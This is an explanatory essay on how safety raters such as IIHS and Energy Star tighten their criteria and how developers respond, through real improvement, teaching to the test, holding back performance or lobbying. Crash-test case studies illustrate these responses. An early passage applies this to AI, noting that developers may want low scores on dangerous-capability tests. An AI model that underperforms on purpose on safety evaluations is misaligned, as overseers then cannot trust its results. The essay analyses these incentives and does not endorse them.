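# Tightening safety evaluation criteria over time, and how developers respond

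## How safety criteria are tightened, and what developers gain by responding

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by car insurers, gives its Top Safety Pick award to cars that do well in its crash tests. It keeps raising the requirements, so an unchanged car can win the award one year and lose it the next.

Bodies that rate products for safety or efficiency commonly tighten their criteria over time. Regulators do this with the energy labels on refrigerators and televisions, and researchers and companies have begun to do something similar for artificial intelligence. If nearly every product gets the top mark, the mark no longer helps anyone choose, so the rater makes it harder to earn. Developers of the rated products, such as carmakers, appliance manufacturers and AI companies, then have to respond if they want the mark back. They may make their products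 safer, but they may also find a cheaper way to earn the same mark or act to slow further tightening.

A *criterion* is something on which a rater judges a product or company, such as a crash test or a published policy. A *threshold* is the result a product needs on a criterion to earn a given rating or award. A *floor* is a minimum that everyone must meet, usually by law, whereas an award goes to those who exceed it. Refrigerators in the US are subject to both. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) explains that federal law caps the electricity a refrigerator of a given size and design may use, and that Energy Star, the government's voluntary label for efficient products, goes to models that use a certain percentage less than the cap. *Saturation* occurs when nearly every product gets the top result. A *ratchet* is the practice of tightening criteria or thresholds over time without loosening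 them.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at the time a company builds it. A *safety framework* is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Because those safeguards are a burden, a developer may have reason to want a low score, unlike a carmaker trying to win a crash-test award.

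### Ways to tighten, and ways to choose the moment

A rater can raise the threshold on a test it already runs. This takes little work and keeps old results comparable with new ones, but developers can meet the higher threshold by doing more of what they did before, including tricks that work only on that test. The rater can also add a test, which catches products that developers had tuned to the existing tests, at least for a while. It can require a feature as standard that it used to accept as an optional extra. This may not improve the feature, but more people get it, whereas a safety system sold only with the most expensive version of a car may win an award and protect few people. Finally, the rater can *rescale*, or redefine the grades so that products at the top of the scale fall to lower grades. This makes room at the top again but causes some confusion, because this year's B may be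 a better product than last year's A.

Raters also differ in how they decide when to tighten, and by how much. Some publish a fixed calendar. Some wait for a market-share trigger, such as half the models on sale qualifying. Some make the best product on sale the next threshold for everyone, and many use their judgement. For a developer, the main difference is how much its own conduct affects the threshold it will face later. A calendar gives it no influence, a market-share trigger gives each developer a little, and a best-product rule gives the leading developer a great deal. When raters use judgement, a developer's influence depends on what the rater looks at and whom it listens to.

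Calendars may not always be the best choice, because they require the rater to guess, years ahead, what will be feasible, and developers usually know more about that than the rater does. Brahm and Poblete (2025), who study workplace pay, use the term "incentive ratcheting" for setting next period's goals from current and past performance. They note that, in a one-period view, the practice has merit because it leaves the employer less uncertain about how productive people are. Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, add that regulators are more likely to base standards on what firms currently achieve when technology is changing fast, because prediction is hardest then. So developers have the most to gain by managing their results in the fields where a rater most needs to learn from those results.

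### What a developer can do

Faced with a tighter criterion, or the prospect of one, a developer has roughly five options:

- It can improve the product, so that the score rises because the product is safer or more efficient in ordinary use.
- It can teach to the test, which means improving the measured result without a matching improvement in what the test is meant to measure.
- It can hold back, keeping performance below what it could achieve so that the next threshold comes out lower.
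- It can leave the scheme and sell without the award, provided it still meets any legal floor.
- It can lobby the rater to loosen the criterion, delay it or write in exceptions.

Developers mix these responses freely, and they can leave a scheme only in part. Houde plotted the efficiency of full-size refrigerators on the US market from 2003 to 2010 and found two peaks, one at the legal minimum and one at the Energy Star requirement. Manufacturers tended to have models at both, so they kept the award for some customers and did without it for others.

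A developer that lobbies against a target by calling it impossible also has reason to hold back, because it can hardly sell a product that meets the target. Amano and Ohashi cite American carmakers in the 1970s, which claimed that they could not meet the emission standards of the 1970 Clean Air Act and won repeated delays. Two months after the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to extend the deadlines, a major manufacturer announced that it could introduce technology that met the standards. Amano and Ohashi presume that manufacturers already had the technology.

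A developer may also want a stricter criterion if it can meet one more cheaply than its rivals can, because the tighter threshold would hurt them more. It may then improve faster to bring about the change. In theory, basing thresholds on performance could therefore either speed up or slow down progress, and evidence is needed to tell which happens.

### Why effort goes where the rater measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the standard account of how rewarding one measured thing draws effort away from everything else. They consider an employer (the "principal") and a worker (the "agent") whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking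 and good writing in favour of the narrow skills on the standardised exam, and thought a flat salary would be better. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed her students answers to statewide test questions to improve her own performance rating.

In the model the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. The employer sees a noisy signal of some of that effort and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on the signal. Suppose there are two tasks, teaching basic skills (task 1, which the exam measures) and teaching higher-order thinking (task 2, which nobody can measure). Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best commission on task 1, as long as the employer wants some of both:

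α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The denominator has the familiar effect of lowering the commission when the measure is noisier or the worker is more averse to risk. The numerator accounts for the second task. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, C₁₂ is positive, and the best commission on the measured task shrinks in proportion to how much the unmeasured one matters. It can even be negative. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the employer should pay more for the measured one.

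They show that the best contract contains no performance pay when effort is interchangeable between tasks and the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured part. A worker will shift time towards whichever task pays more, and since the unmeasured task pays nothing, any commission on the measured one leads the worker to put all their effort into it.

It is unclear how far this argument applies to safety ratings. An award does work like a commission, and its value comes from buyers. Houde estimates that the Energy Star label let firms charge between 1 and 6% more for a refrigerator. But the argument for flat pay assumes that people will do some good work without a reward. That seems fair for most teachers but is less clear for a company in a close race with its competitors, and a rater cannot put a company on a salary anyway. Still, a strong reward on a poorly measured criterion can be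 worse than a weak one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider agents who manipulate the measure itself, as with accounting figures, and conclude that the employer should then balance the waste from manipulation against the real work that the incentive produces.

Suppose an award is worth 6 to a developer whose product scores 66 against a threshold of 70. Each point of real improvement costs 2, while a point that exists only on the test costs 0.5. Earning the four missing points through real improvement would cost 8, which is more than the award is worth. Earning them only on the test would cost 2 and leave a gain of 4, so the developer teaches to the test.

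Raising the threshold does not help here. Test-only effort continues to benefit the developer until the gap reaches twelve points, so the rater could raise the threshold from 70 to 77 and the score could rise by eleven points without any improvement in safety.

Suppose instead that the rater switches to a *held-out test*, one whose items or conditions developers do not see in advance, and that only a fifth of each test-only point now shows up in the score. The developer would need twenty such points to gain four, at a cost of 10. Real improvement is now cheaper, since it still costs 8, but the award is worth only 6. The developer would lose money either way, so it will go without the award. It would improve the product only if the award were worth more than 8.

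| Value of the award | Test that developers know in advance | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Teaches to the test, gains 4 | Does nothing, gains 0 |
| 9 | Teaches to the test, gains 7 | Improves the product, gains 1 |

In the example, secrecy achieves nothing without a valuable award, and a more valuable award without secrecy only makes test-only effort more profitable. The held-out test also has to remove most of the gain from test-only effort. If half of each test-only point survived instead of a fifth, the test-only route would cost 4, still less than the award, and the developer would carry on as before. Real improvement costs less than the test-only route only if less than a quarter of each point survives.

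These numbers leave out other benefits that a safer product may bring, such as fewer lawsuits. If each real point brought the developer 1 in such benefits, the real route would turn from a loss of 2 into a gain of 2. Against the known test, that is still less than the 4 from test-only effort.

### Why a developer may hold back

The problem described so far arises within a single round of testing. A second problem arises when the rater uses this year's results to set next year's threshold.

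Factory workers understood the ratchet effect long before economists modelled it. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, quote interviews that the sociologist Stanley Mathewson published in 1931. At one large tyre plant, the company cut the piece rate after workers raised their earnings to $12 a day. After that, they kept their earnings to $7. One worker said they could do much more, "but we are careful not to."

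Economists took up the problem through Soviet planning, where the authorities commonly set an enterprise's next target from its latest output. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, treats the enterprise as weighing the higher reward for good performance now against the more ambitious targets that will follow from it. The *ratchet effect* is the result: holding back performance now because good performance would lead to a harder target later. (The ratchet is the rater's practice. The ratchet effect is what developers do about it.)

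Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, worked out what happens when the planner can change the rules each period. A firm is either efficient or inefficient, and only the firm knows which. The planner wants even an inefficient firm to produce something, so it must offer terms that such a firm will accept, and these give an efficient firm a comfortable profit. The efficient firm keeps that profit only until its performance shows that it is efficient, because the planner then sets harder terms.

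If the efficient firm produces as little as an inefficient firm would, it gives up some profit this period but keeps its easy terms next period. It discounts the later profit somewhat because it lies in the future. If the loss now outweighs the discounted gain, the firm produces more and reveals that it is efficient. If the loss is small enough, it imitates the inefficient firm, and in between it sometimes does one and sometimes the other. The planner can raise the reward for output in the first period until imitation becomes too expensive. In the better-behaved versions of the model it does this, paying more than it would if there were no second period.

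The planner would do at least as well, and often better, by announcing at the start how it will revise the terms and then sticking to that plan. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners rarely do this. The promise may not be credible, because the planner can later change the rules and a successor may not feel bound by them. Long-term schemes also take a lot of work to design. New information arrives from other sources, and a scheme that provided for all of it in advance would be very complicated. Freixas and colleagues point to the regulation of car emissions as a parallel outside the Soviet Union. A safety rater that does not yet know which tests it will want in three years is in much the same position.

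Without making a full commitment, the rater can still wait longer between revisions. Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model*, published four years before the article on the ratchet principle, described a reform that was meant to keep the coefficients fixed for a whole five-year plan. He judged that the longer lag made holding back much less attractive but did not remove the temptation.

The same reform also addressed the problem of enterprises understating their capacity to get a low target. Each enterprise set its own target. It earned a bonus for every unit it promised and a smaller one for every unit it delivered beyond that, and it paid a penalty larger than the first bonus for every promised unit it failed to deliver. Suppose the rates are 1, 0.7 and 1.3. An enterprise that can make 100 units but promises only 90 gets 7 for the last ten instead of 10. If it promises 110, it gains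 10 for the extra promise but loses 13 for the shortfall. It therefore does best by promising the 100 units it can make. Weitzman thought the scheme clever but wanted to see how it worked in practice before judging it.

A simple numerical example also shows the ratchet effect. Suppose a developer can already score 80, and each further point of real improvement costs 2. This year's threshold is 70, the award for meeting the threshold is worth 6 each year, and next year's threshold will be the developer's score this year plus 5. If the developer scores 80, it wins this year but faces a threshold of 85. Five more points would cost 10, which is more than the award is worth, so it gives up and earns only 6 over the two years. If it holds its score to 70 instead, next year's threshold is 75, which it can already meet, so it earns 12. Over three years, it can score 70, 75 and 80 and earn 18, and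 its published results will show steady improvement even though the product has not improved.

The threshold could instead follow the whole field. Suppose there are twenty developers, and next year's threshold is their average score plus 5. If the other nineteen average 72, our developer brings the average to 72.4 by scoring 80 or to 71.9 by scoring 70, so the threshold is either 77.4 or 76.9. The developer can meet both and earns 12 either way, so it gains nothing by holding back. Holding back could help if the threshold were just out of reach, but scoring ten points lower reduces the threshold by only half a point. At 2 a point, that is worth at most 1, compared with 6 before. Almost any benefit from selling the better product will outweigh it.

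Research on sales targets supports the same design. Carmen Aranda, Javier Arellano and Tony Dávila studied target-setting over five years at a company with hundreds of branches and found that targets worked best when they took into account how other employees in similar roles had done (summarised by IESE, a Spanish business school, 2015).

But a rule based on the whole field discourages holding back only if the threshold really depends on many developers acting independently. If all twenty developers hold back together, the average falls by the full amount they hold back, and in a field of three or four, firms might manage this without an explicit agreement. A rule based on the best product on the market doesn't prevent holding back either, because the leading developer alone sets the threshold and is in the same position as a developer whose target is set by its own score.

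Amano and Ohashi examined such a rule. Under Japan's Top Runner programme, televisions sold from 2012 onwards had to be about as efficient as the most efficient model on sale when the regulator set the standard, around February 2009. The efficiency of the best new models jumped at about that date, which fits the idea that firms had been waiting for the regulator to finish measuring. The jump appeared only among full-HD sets, where manufacturers' costs were similar. Because this pattern alone cannot establish firms' motives, Amano and Ohashi also built a model of the market and simulated what firms would have done under different incentives. They found that firms generally preferred to hold back efficiency improvements, and they found no sign that firms had an incentive to improve early in order to burden rivals with a stricter standard.

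Michaelis and Ziesemer (2015) modelled two firms under a rule like Japan's. Both firms offered less efficient products before the standard and more efficient ones afterwards, and total energy use over the two periods came out the same. In their model, holding back delays improvement without reducing the total. That may be acceptable for refrigerators, but the delay itself is harmful when a serious accident could happen in the meantime.

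Developers will not necessarily game a rater who looks at past results. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study of managers' targets that used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found strong evidence that superiors raise targets after a good year. But it rejected the ratchet effect, because managers who had done well later perceived their next targets as easier, so they had apparently not been penalized for their success. This pattern was strongest where long-term commitments were more credible, roughly as the theory of Freixas and colleagues implies. An older theoretical paper, *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (1987), showed that managers who receive a fixed bonus for reaching a target and something more for exceeding it, a scheme similar to a safety award, hold back only under certain conditions.

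Competition also affects whether people hide their ability. Charness and colleagues had laboratory subjects play firms and workers over two stages, with talented workers free to conceal their talent in the first. When each worker had to stay with the same firm, many did conceal it. When players could change partners between stages, concealment nearly disappeared, whether firms or workers were in short supply. Talented workers either had another firm to go to or could not be sure of meeting the same firm again. Earlier experiments had given mixed results, and it is unclear what would correspond to "another firm" for a developer who faces one dominant rater. The closest equivalent may be customers who will pay for a better product regardless of its rating.

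The ratchet effect therefore seems most worrying when a developer can see the rule, can move the threshold through its own results, and loses little in the market by waiting.

### Telling real improvement from teaching to the test

Average scores can rise because products improve, because developers prepare better for the tests, or because developers gradually release improvements they had held back. Amano and Ohashi warn that policymakers tend to read a jump in quality as proof that a standard has sped up innovation, when the jump may have occurred because developers had delayed improvements beforehand. Telling these causes apart requires evidence other than the average score.

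The most direct evidence comes from outcomes in use, such as deaths and injuries per car on the road, electricity use recorded by household meters, and incidents after an AI model's release. If the products that gained most on the test also do better in ordinary life, the test has measured something real. But this evidence comes late, and many other things affect it. People who buy highly rated cars may drive more carefully, and roads and speed limits change in the same years as the cars do. The evidence is weaker still for rare disasters, because even a moderately unsafe product would be expected to go a few years without one.

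Results on untested variants come faster. The rater, or someone independent of it, changes the test in a way that should not matter to a generally safe product, for example by altering the angle of the crash or rewording the questions. In the example of the award worth 6, a developer who went from 66 to 70 through real improvement would still score about 70 on the variant. One who reached 70 through test-only effort would keep a fifth of the gain and score 66.8. The main risk is that the variant is harder, in which case products with real improvements would also score lower. A careful evaluator therefore checks whether the gap between scores on the familiar test and the variant widened after the familiar test began to count towards the award.

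Another pattern is *bunching*, an unusual concentration of products just on the passing side of a threshold. Detecting it requires only a list of scores. Houde's refrigerators are a clear example. The Energy Star requirement moved from 10% below the legal maximum energy use to 15% in 2004 and 20% in 2008. Each time, the cluster of models moved with it, and few models exceeded the requirement unless a stricter one was coming. Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, found that carmakers adjusted their fuel economy ratings precisely enough to just qualify for better treatment under policies that tie taxes or subsidies to a cut-off.

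Bunching shows that developers aim at the threshold, but by itself it does not show how they reach it. A refrigerator that uses exactly 20% less electricity than the law allows may really use 20% less, and its maker may have stopped there because a pass-or-fail label doesn't reward further savings. Houde argues in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* that such certificates can crowd out high quality for this reason, but also allows that manufacturers might be holding back innovations to influence the next requirement. All these explanations predict the same bunching at the threshold.

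Scores just below the threshold may provide a little more information. If the award is worth 6 and developers must spend 2 on each real point, only those within three points of the threshold will try to reach it, so few scores will remain between 67 and 70. If they can gain test-only points for 0.5 each, developers with scores as low as 58 will also reach it. A wide gap in scores below the threshold is therefore a sign that points are easy to gain. This may be because the technology is good or because the test is easy to game. To tell which, evaluators have to return to the untested variants and to what happens in use.

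## US crash-test awards: the IIHS Top Safety Pick

There is evidence of both kinds for the Top Safety Pick award: results from a crash-test variant that carmakers had not expected, and death rates from real crashes. Both come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which gives the award.

Three insurers' associations founded IIHS in 1959 to support other people's work on road safety, and about a decade later it became a research organisation itself, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. Insurers and their associations fund it entirely, as IIHS's *Member groups* shows. Its more than 100 member companies together write 94% of private car liability premiums in the US, and IIHS's *Membership* explains that each pays in proportion to its premiums. Insurers pay out when people crash, so they have reason to want safer cars, and they lose nothing if few cars win the award.

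IIHS cannot keep a car off the market. A federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, sets the legal minimum for safety and runs its own crash tests. Kelley Blue Book's *45 vehicles win top IIHS safety award* (2026) notes that the IIHS tests tend to be tougher because the regulator has to follow a long policy process and allow industry input, while IIHS can change its criteria more easily. Carmakers are free to ignore the award, but WardsAuto (2026) reports that surveys of dealers suggest good safety ratings help sell cars.

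IIHS rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor in most of its tests. To win an award, a car must reach a set rating in every required test, so a very good result in one test cannot make up for a bad one in another. IIHS's *2006 Top Safety Picks* required only good ratings in one frontal crash test and one side test, plus a good or acceptable rating for head restraints. IIHS added a higher tier, Top Safety Pick+, in 2013. The table shows the main changes since then. The "rear-seat test" is a newer version of the original frontal test with a second dummy in the back.

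| Model year | Top Safety Pick | Top Safety Pick+ | Winners at first count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | No small overlap requirement | At least acceptable in the driver-side small overlap test | 130 |
| 2018 | Acceptable or good headlights | Good headlights; acceptable or good in the passenger-side small overlap test | 62 |
| 2023 | Acceptable or good in a tougher side test | Good in the tougher side test; automatic braking for pedestrians at night | 48 |
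| 2024 | Good in the tougher side test | Acceptable or good in the rear-seat test | 71 |
| 2025 | At least acceptable in the rear-seat test | Good in the rear-seat test | 48 |
| 2026 | Good in the rear-seat test | Good pedestrian braking; acceptable or good in a new vehicle-to-vehicle braking test | 63 |

A new test usually counts towards the higher award first and the lower one about a year later, and an acceptable rating is often enough at first. Carmakers can therefore predict many of the requirements for next year's lower award from this year's higher one. IIHS also announces changes in advance. In February 2023, it published the main changes for 2024 along with the 2023 criteria (IIHS, 2023).

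The last column's figures for 2024, 2025 and 2026 (71, 48 and 63 winners) are counts from late February or March of each year, and the lists grow as IIHS tests more cars. By December 2025, that year's list had grown from 48 winners to 84, of which 66 held the higher award, as IIHS (2025) reported. The number of cars holding the higher award rose from 36 in March 2025 to 45 in March 2026. Kelley Blue Book described the 45 as a fall from 66, but that compares the first count for 2026 with the final count for 2025.

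The drop from 71 to 48 winning models was entirely in the lower award, which counted the rear-seat test for the first time in 2025. In 2024, 49 models won the lower award and 22 the higher, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *IIHS challenges automakers with tougher TOP SAFETY PICK award criteria* (2024). A year later, 12 won the lower award and 36 the higher, even though the higher award had become harder to win (IIHS, 2025). A plausible explanation is that carmakers who wanted the higher award had already started work on the back seat, and that those content with the lower one had not.

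### The small overlap test

IIHS added the small overlap test in 2012 because people were still dying in frontal crashes even though virtually all cars earned a good rating in its original frontal test. In the original test, 40% of the car's width strikes a barrier. In a study at the time, IIHS attributed about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars to small overlaps, in which only the front corner hits another car, a tree or a pole.

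In the small overlap front test, described in IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), a car travels at 40 mph into a rigid barrier that overlaps only 25% of its width, on the driver's side. The barrier often misses the frame rail, the beam that would otherwise absorb much of the impact, so the occupant compartment and other structures have to manage most of the energy. A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat. Engineers base the rating on how far the crash pushes the structure into the occupant's space (intrusion), the injuries predicted from the dummy's measurements, and how well the belt and airbags control the dummy's movement.

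When the programme began, about 10% of the cars tested earned a good rating and 40% were rated poor. Carmakers responded quickly. Autoblog's *IIHS says these are the safest cars of 2013* (2013) reports that five carmakers redesigned midsize cars with the test in mind, and that Ford and Nissan altered the structure of 2013 models already in production. Subaru and Volkswagen changed the airbag control modules on the production line so that the side curtain airbags would deploy. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

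The award criteria were lenient at first. Under IIHS's *2013 Top Safety Picks*, a car could win the lower award with any small overlap rating, and the higher award allowed one acceptable rating among five tests. In 2014 IIHS made the small overlap test count for both awards, and the combined number of winners fell from 130 to 39, according to MotorwayAmerica's *Twenty-two vehicles earn Top Safety Pick + in IIHS ratings*. Some of the cars that dropped out had done badly, but IIHS had not yet tested others.

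### What happened on the passenger side

All of these ratings came from crashes on the driver's side. In 2016 IIHS took seven small SUVs with good ratings and ran the same crash on the other side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results as the ratings the cars would have received:

| Model | Driver side | Passenger side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
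| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger side than on the driver side, and the door opened, which could let the passenger be thrown out in a real crash. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the door's hinge pillar tore off completely.

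With the bumper covers removed, engineers could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on the driver and passenger sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but also had substantially more intrusion on the passenger side. Becky Mueller, the IIHS engineer who led the study, had found earlier that automakers most often responded to the small overlap test by strengthening the occupant compartment, sometimes with a different material or a few extra millimetres of thickness. Such changes aren't visible from outside, and IIHS thought it likely that Subaru and Mazda had made them only on the driver's side.

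As with any untested variant, the passenger-side crash may have been a slightly harder test. The structures that hold the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's footwell, and the passenger's side has nothing equivalent. But that would affect all seven cars, and three of them had similar structural performance on both sides. (One of these, the Encore, lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between two airbags.)

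IIHS also ran the original frontal test on the passenger side of two of the cars, the CR-V and the RAV4. The results differed little from the driver's side, and both cars would have earned good ratings. Mueller's explanation was that carmakers design many models for the world market, and countries with right-hand-drive cars run this test on that side. The RAV4 thus protected both front seats in the original test, which testers somewhere ran on each side, but only one seat in the small overlap test, which only IIHS ran, and on one side. The comparison relies on single crashes, and only two cars had the extra check, but the difference is hard to explain unless Toyota was designing for the tests.

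The driver's protection was real, so this was not purely teaching to the test. But the passenger did not get that protection, and a buyer could not have learned this from the car's good rating. More than 1,600 right-front passengers died in frontal crashes in the US in 2014.

IIHS bears some of the responsibility for carmakers' focus on the driver's side. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said that this focus was no surprise and that "we encouraged them to do that in the short term". Every car has a driver but many have no front passenger, so quick driver-side changes to many models would do the most good at first. Zuby hoped that carmakers would in time bring the passenger side up to the same level. The choice was defensible, but IIHS could not tell whether carmakers were doing this until it ran the crash test on the passenger side.

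IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017. For 2018, it required a passenger-side rating of acceptable or good for the higher award (*2018 Top Safety Picks*). For 2019, it required a good rating for the higher award and an acceptable or good rating for the lower one (*Challenge accepted*, 2018). For 2022, both awards required good ratings on the driver and passenger sides (*2022 Top Safety Picks*).

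In the first official round, ten of 13 midsize cars earned good ratings (Schmitz, 2017, *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*), a much better result than the seven SUVs had achieved. These were different vehicles, and their makers had known for a year that a rating might be coming, so comparing the two sets of results cannot show how much any carmaker had improved. By 2023, virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides. Consumer Reports' *15 cars earn 2018 IIHS Top Safety Pick Plus rating* credited the yearly tightening with improving protection for drivers and then for passengers.

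Some of the later passenger-side ratings are based on crash tests that carmakers ran themselves. If a model already has a good driver-side rating, its maker may run the passenger-side test itself and send IIHS the video and data. IIHS then assigns the rating and occasionally runs an audit test. This lets IIHS rate more models than it could crash itself, but it relies on the audits to deter cheating.

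### Deaths in real crashes

In 2023 IIHS published a study of whether drivers were less likely to die in frontal crashes if their cars had better driver-side small overlap ratings. It covered crashes between 2012 and 2020. The researchers used each car's identification number to find its make, model and year, and matched these to its rating. For each rating, they divided the number of driver deaths by the number of police-reported frontal crashes, and adjusted the result for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver demographics.

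Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated cars. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones.

These figures may be too low because federal crash databases do not record enough detail to identify small overlap crashes. The study therefore had to count all frontal crashes, including many that the test was never meant to address. If small overlap crashes account for a quarter of driver deaths in frontal crashes, and a good rating helps only in those crashes, a 12% reduction in deaths overall would mean a 48% reduction in small overlap deaths. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate of a quarter included serious injuries and covered only cars that did well in the original test. A stronger compartment probably also helps in some other frontal crashes, which would make the reduction in small overlap deaths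 smaller than 48%.

Other features of the study could push the estimate up. Many good ratings came after a redesign, so good-rated cars tend to be newer designs than poor-rated ones and may have other improvements, such as better airbags. The adjustments that IIHS lists do not include the age of the design or its other safety equipment. IIHS was also assessing its own test, which it has an interest in showing works. An outside team would find it hard to repeat the analysis exactly, since an affiliate of IIHS owns the software that decodes the identification numbers. Some survival advantage still seems likely, but the 12% figure is less certain.

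Most of the benefit comes from getting out of the bottom two ratings. Moving from marginal to acceptable is associated with a further benefit of six percentage points, and moving from acceptable to good with only one, which is too small a difference to read much into. Yet much of the tightening in the award consists of requiring a good rating where acceptable used to be enough. For the small overlap test, at least, these results give little reason to think that moving from acceptable to good saves many drivers.

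IIHS has reported larger effects for its older tests. A 2011 study of ten years of crashes found that drivers of cars rated good in the original side test were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. For the original frontal test, *Reducing deaths and injuries from risky driving and big vehicles* (Kidd, 2026) gives a 46% lower risk of death in head-on crashes between similar vehicles. These two figures cover only the types of crash that the tests imitate, while the 12% covers all frontal crashes. Each new test may achieve less than the last, but comparing these figures is not enough to show it.

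National death counts are even less helpful. US road deaths rose by 30% between 2014 and 2022, to 42,721, while the award became harder to win. But IIHS notes in its strategic plan that deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists rose by 49%. None of the tests discussed so far would have protected them. Drivers may also be taking more risks, and older cars stay on the road for many years after the criteria change.

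### The same pattern in side crashes and the back seat

The side test went through a similar cycle. When IIHS introduced it in 2003, only about one model in five earned a good rating. By 2021 almost every current model did, but side impacts had still accounted for 23% of deaths among people in passenger vehicles in 2019. Many of those deaths came from crashes at higher speeds than the test used.

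IIHS therefore made the test more severe. It increased the weight of the barrier that strikes the car from 3,300 to 4,200 pounds and its speed from 31 to 37 mph. Together these changes raise the crash energy by 82%. The added speed contributes more than the added weight because energy rises with the square of speed. The new barrier also bends around the pillar between the front and rear doors, as the front of a real SUV tends to.

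IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) gives the first results. All 20 small SUVs had good ratings in the original test. In the new test, one was rated good, nine acceptable, eight marginal and two poor. In the worst structural result, the Honda HR-V's pillar began to tear away from the frame and the side of the car caved in almost to the centre of the driver's seat.

Cars with the same top mark in the original side test ranged from good to poor at a somewhat higher speed, so buyers could no longer use the old rating to tell these cars apart. Carmakers had little to gain from protection beyond what the old test measured, and many seem to have provided no more than that. The results do not show that carmakers had gamed the original test, since any car will do worse in a harder crash and the original side test has the strongest survival figures of any IIHS test.

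Other classes did better than the small SUVs. IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* reports mostly good ratings, with two models rated acceptable and six marginal. Of 11 small cars, two were rated good, five acceptable and four poor, according to IIHS's *Small car performance is a mixed bag in new side crash test* (2022). When IIHS added the new test to the award criteria in 2023, along with stricter rules on headlights and pedestrian braking, the number of winners fell from 101 to 48.

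At the same time, IIHS dropped three saturated tests from the criteria: roof strength, head restraints and low-speed braking. Dropping the roof test loosened the criteria on paper but had little practical effect, because federal law had required roofs of similar strength since 2009. IIHS began designing harder tests for head restraints and braking.

The rear-seat test resembles the passenger-side episode more closely. To do well in the original frontal test, carmakers had strengthened the structure, improved the airbags and developed seat belts that absorb some of the force of a crash. They put many of these improvements only in the front, where the dummy was. As a result, a belted adult in a newer car has a higher risk of fatal injury in the back seat than in the front, although the back is still the safest place for children under 13. In 2022 IIHS added a second dummy, the size of a small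 woman or a 12-year-old, behind the driver.

About 60% of the 2025 models that IIHS had tested by March 2025 earned an acceptable or good rating. No minivan from 2023 to 2025 did, although minivans are sold as family cars. None was among the award winners announced in March 2026.

### When a small fix is a real one

The 2026 Hyundai Palisade, a midsize SUV, won the lower award in December 2025 with an acceptable rating in the rear-seat test. Under the 2026 criteria, that rating is too low for either award, so Palisades built before Hyundai changed the rear seat belt buckles in November 2025 no longer qualify. IIHS (2026) reported in May that those built after the change earn a good rating and the higher award.

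Other carmakers have made similar changes mid-production. The Nissan Kicks' rating in the rear-seat test rose from poor to good when Nissan changed the rear seat belts in June 2026, IIHS (2026) reported in October. The Kia Telluride qualifies only if it was built after June 2026, when Kia replaced headlights rated marginal with ones rated good, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026).

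The size of a design change is a poor guide to its value, though it is natural to be suspicious when a new buckle takes a car from no award to the highest one. A seat belt is the main thing holding a passenger in place, so a better one could help in many kinds of crash. The extra structure on the driver's side of the RAV4 was a much bigger piece of engineering, but it did nothing for the front passenger.

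The rear-seat test uses one dummy size, in one seat and at one speed, so it doesn't show how far the benefit extends beyond those conditions. If the new buckles also protect a large man, or someone sitting on the other side of the car, Hyundai has made the Palisade safer in ordinary use. But if they help only a small person behind the driver at 40 mph, the rating overstates the improvement. IIHS could find out with a few extra crash tests, as it did for the passenger side in 2016. Data from real crashes would take longer to collect, since the small overlap study needed nine years of it.

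Until then, the best way to judge a change is probably by how it works. A belt that spreads the load over stronger parts of the body should work in most frontal crashes. A change to airbag software, like those that Subaru and Volkswagen made in response to the small overlap test, is harder to judge from outside. It improves safety much more if the software now detects corner impacts in general than if it detects only those that closely resemble the IIHS barrier test.

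Even a real fix benefits only people who buy cars built after the change. Two Palisades of the same model year can look identical, so a used-car buyer has to check the build date to know which one the award covers.

### Passing before the award required it

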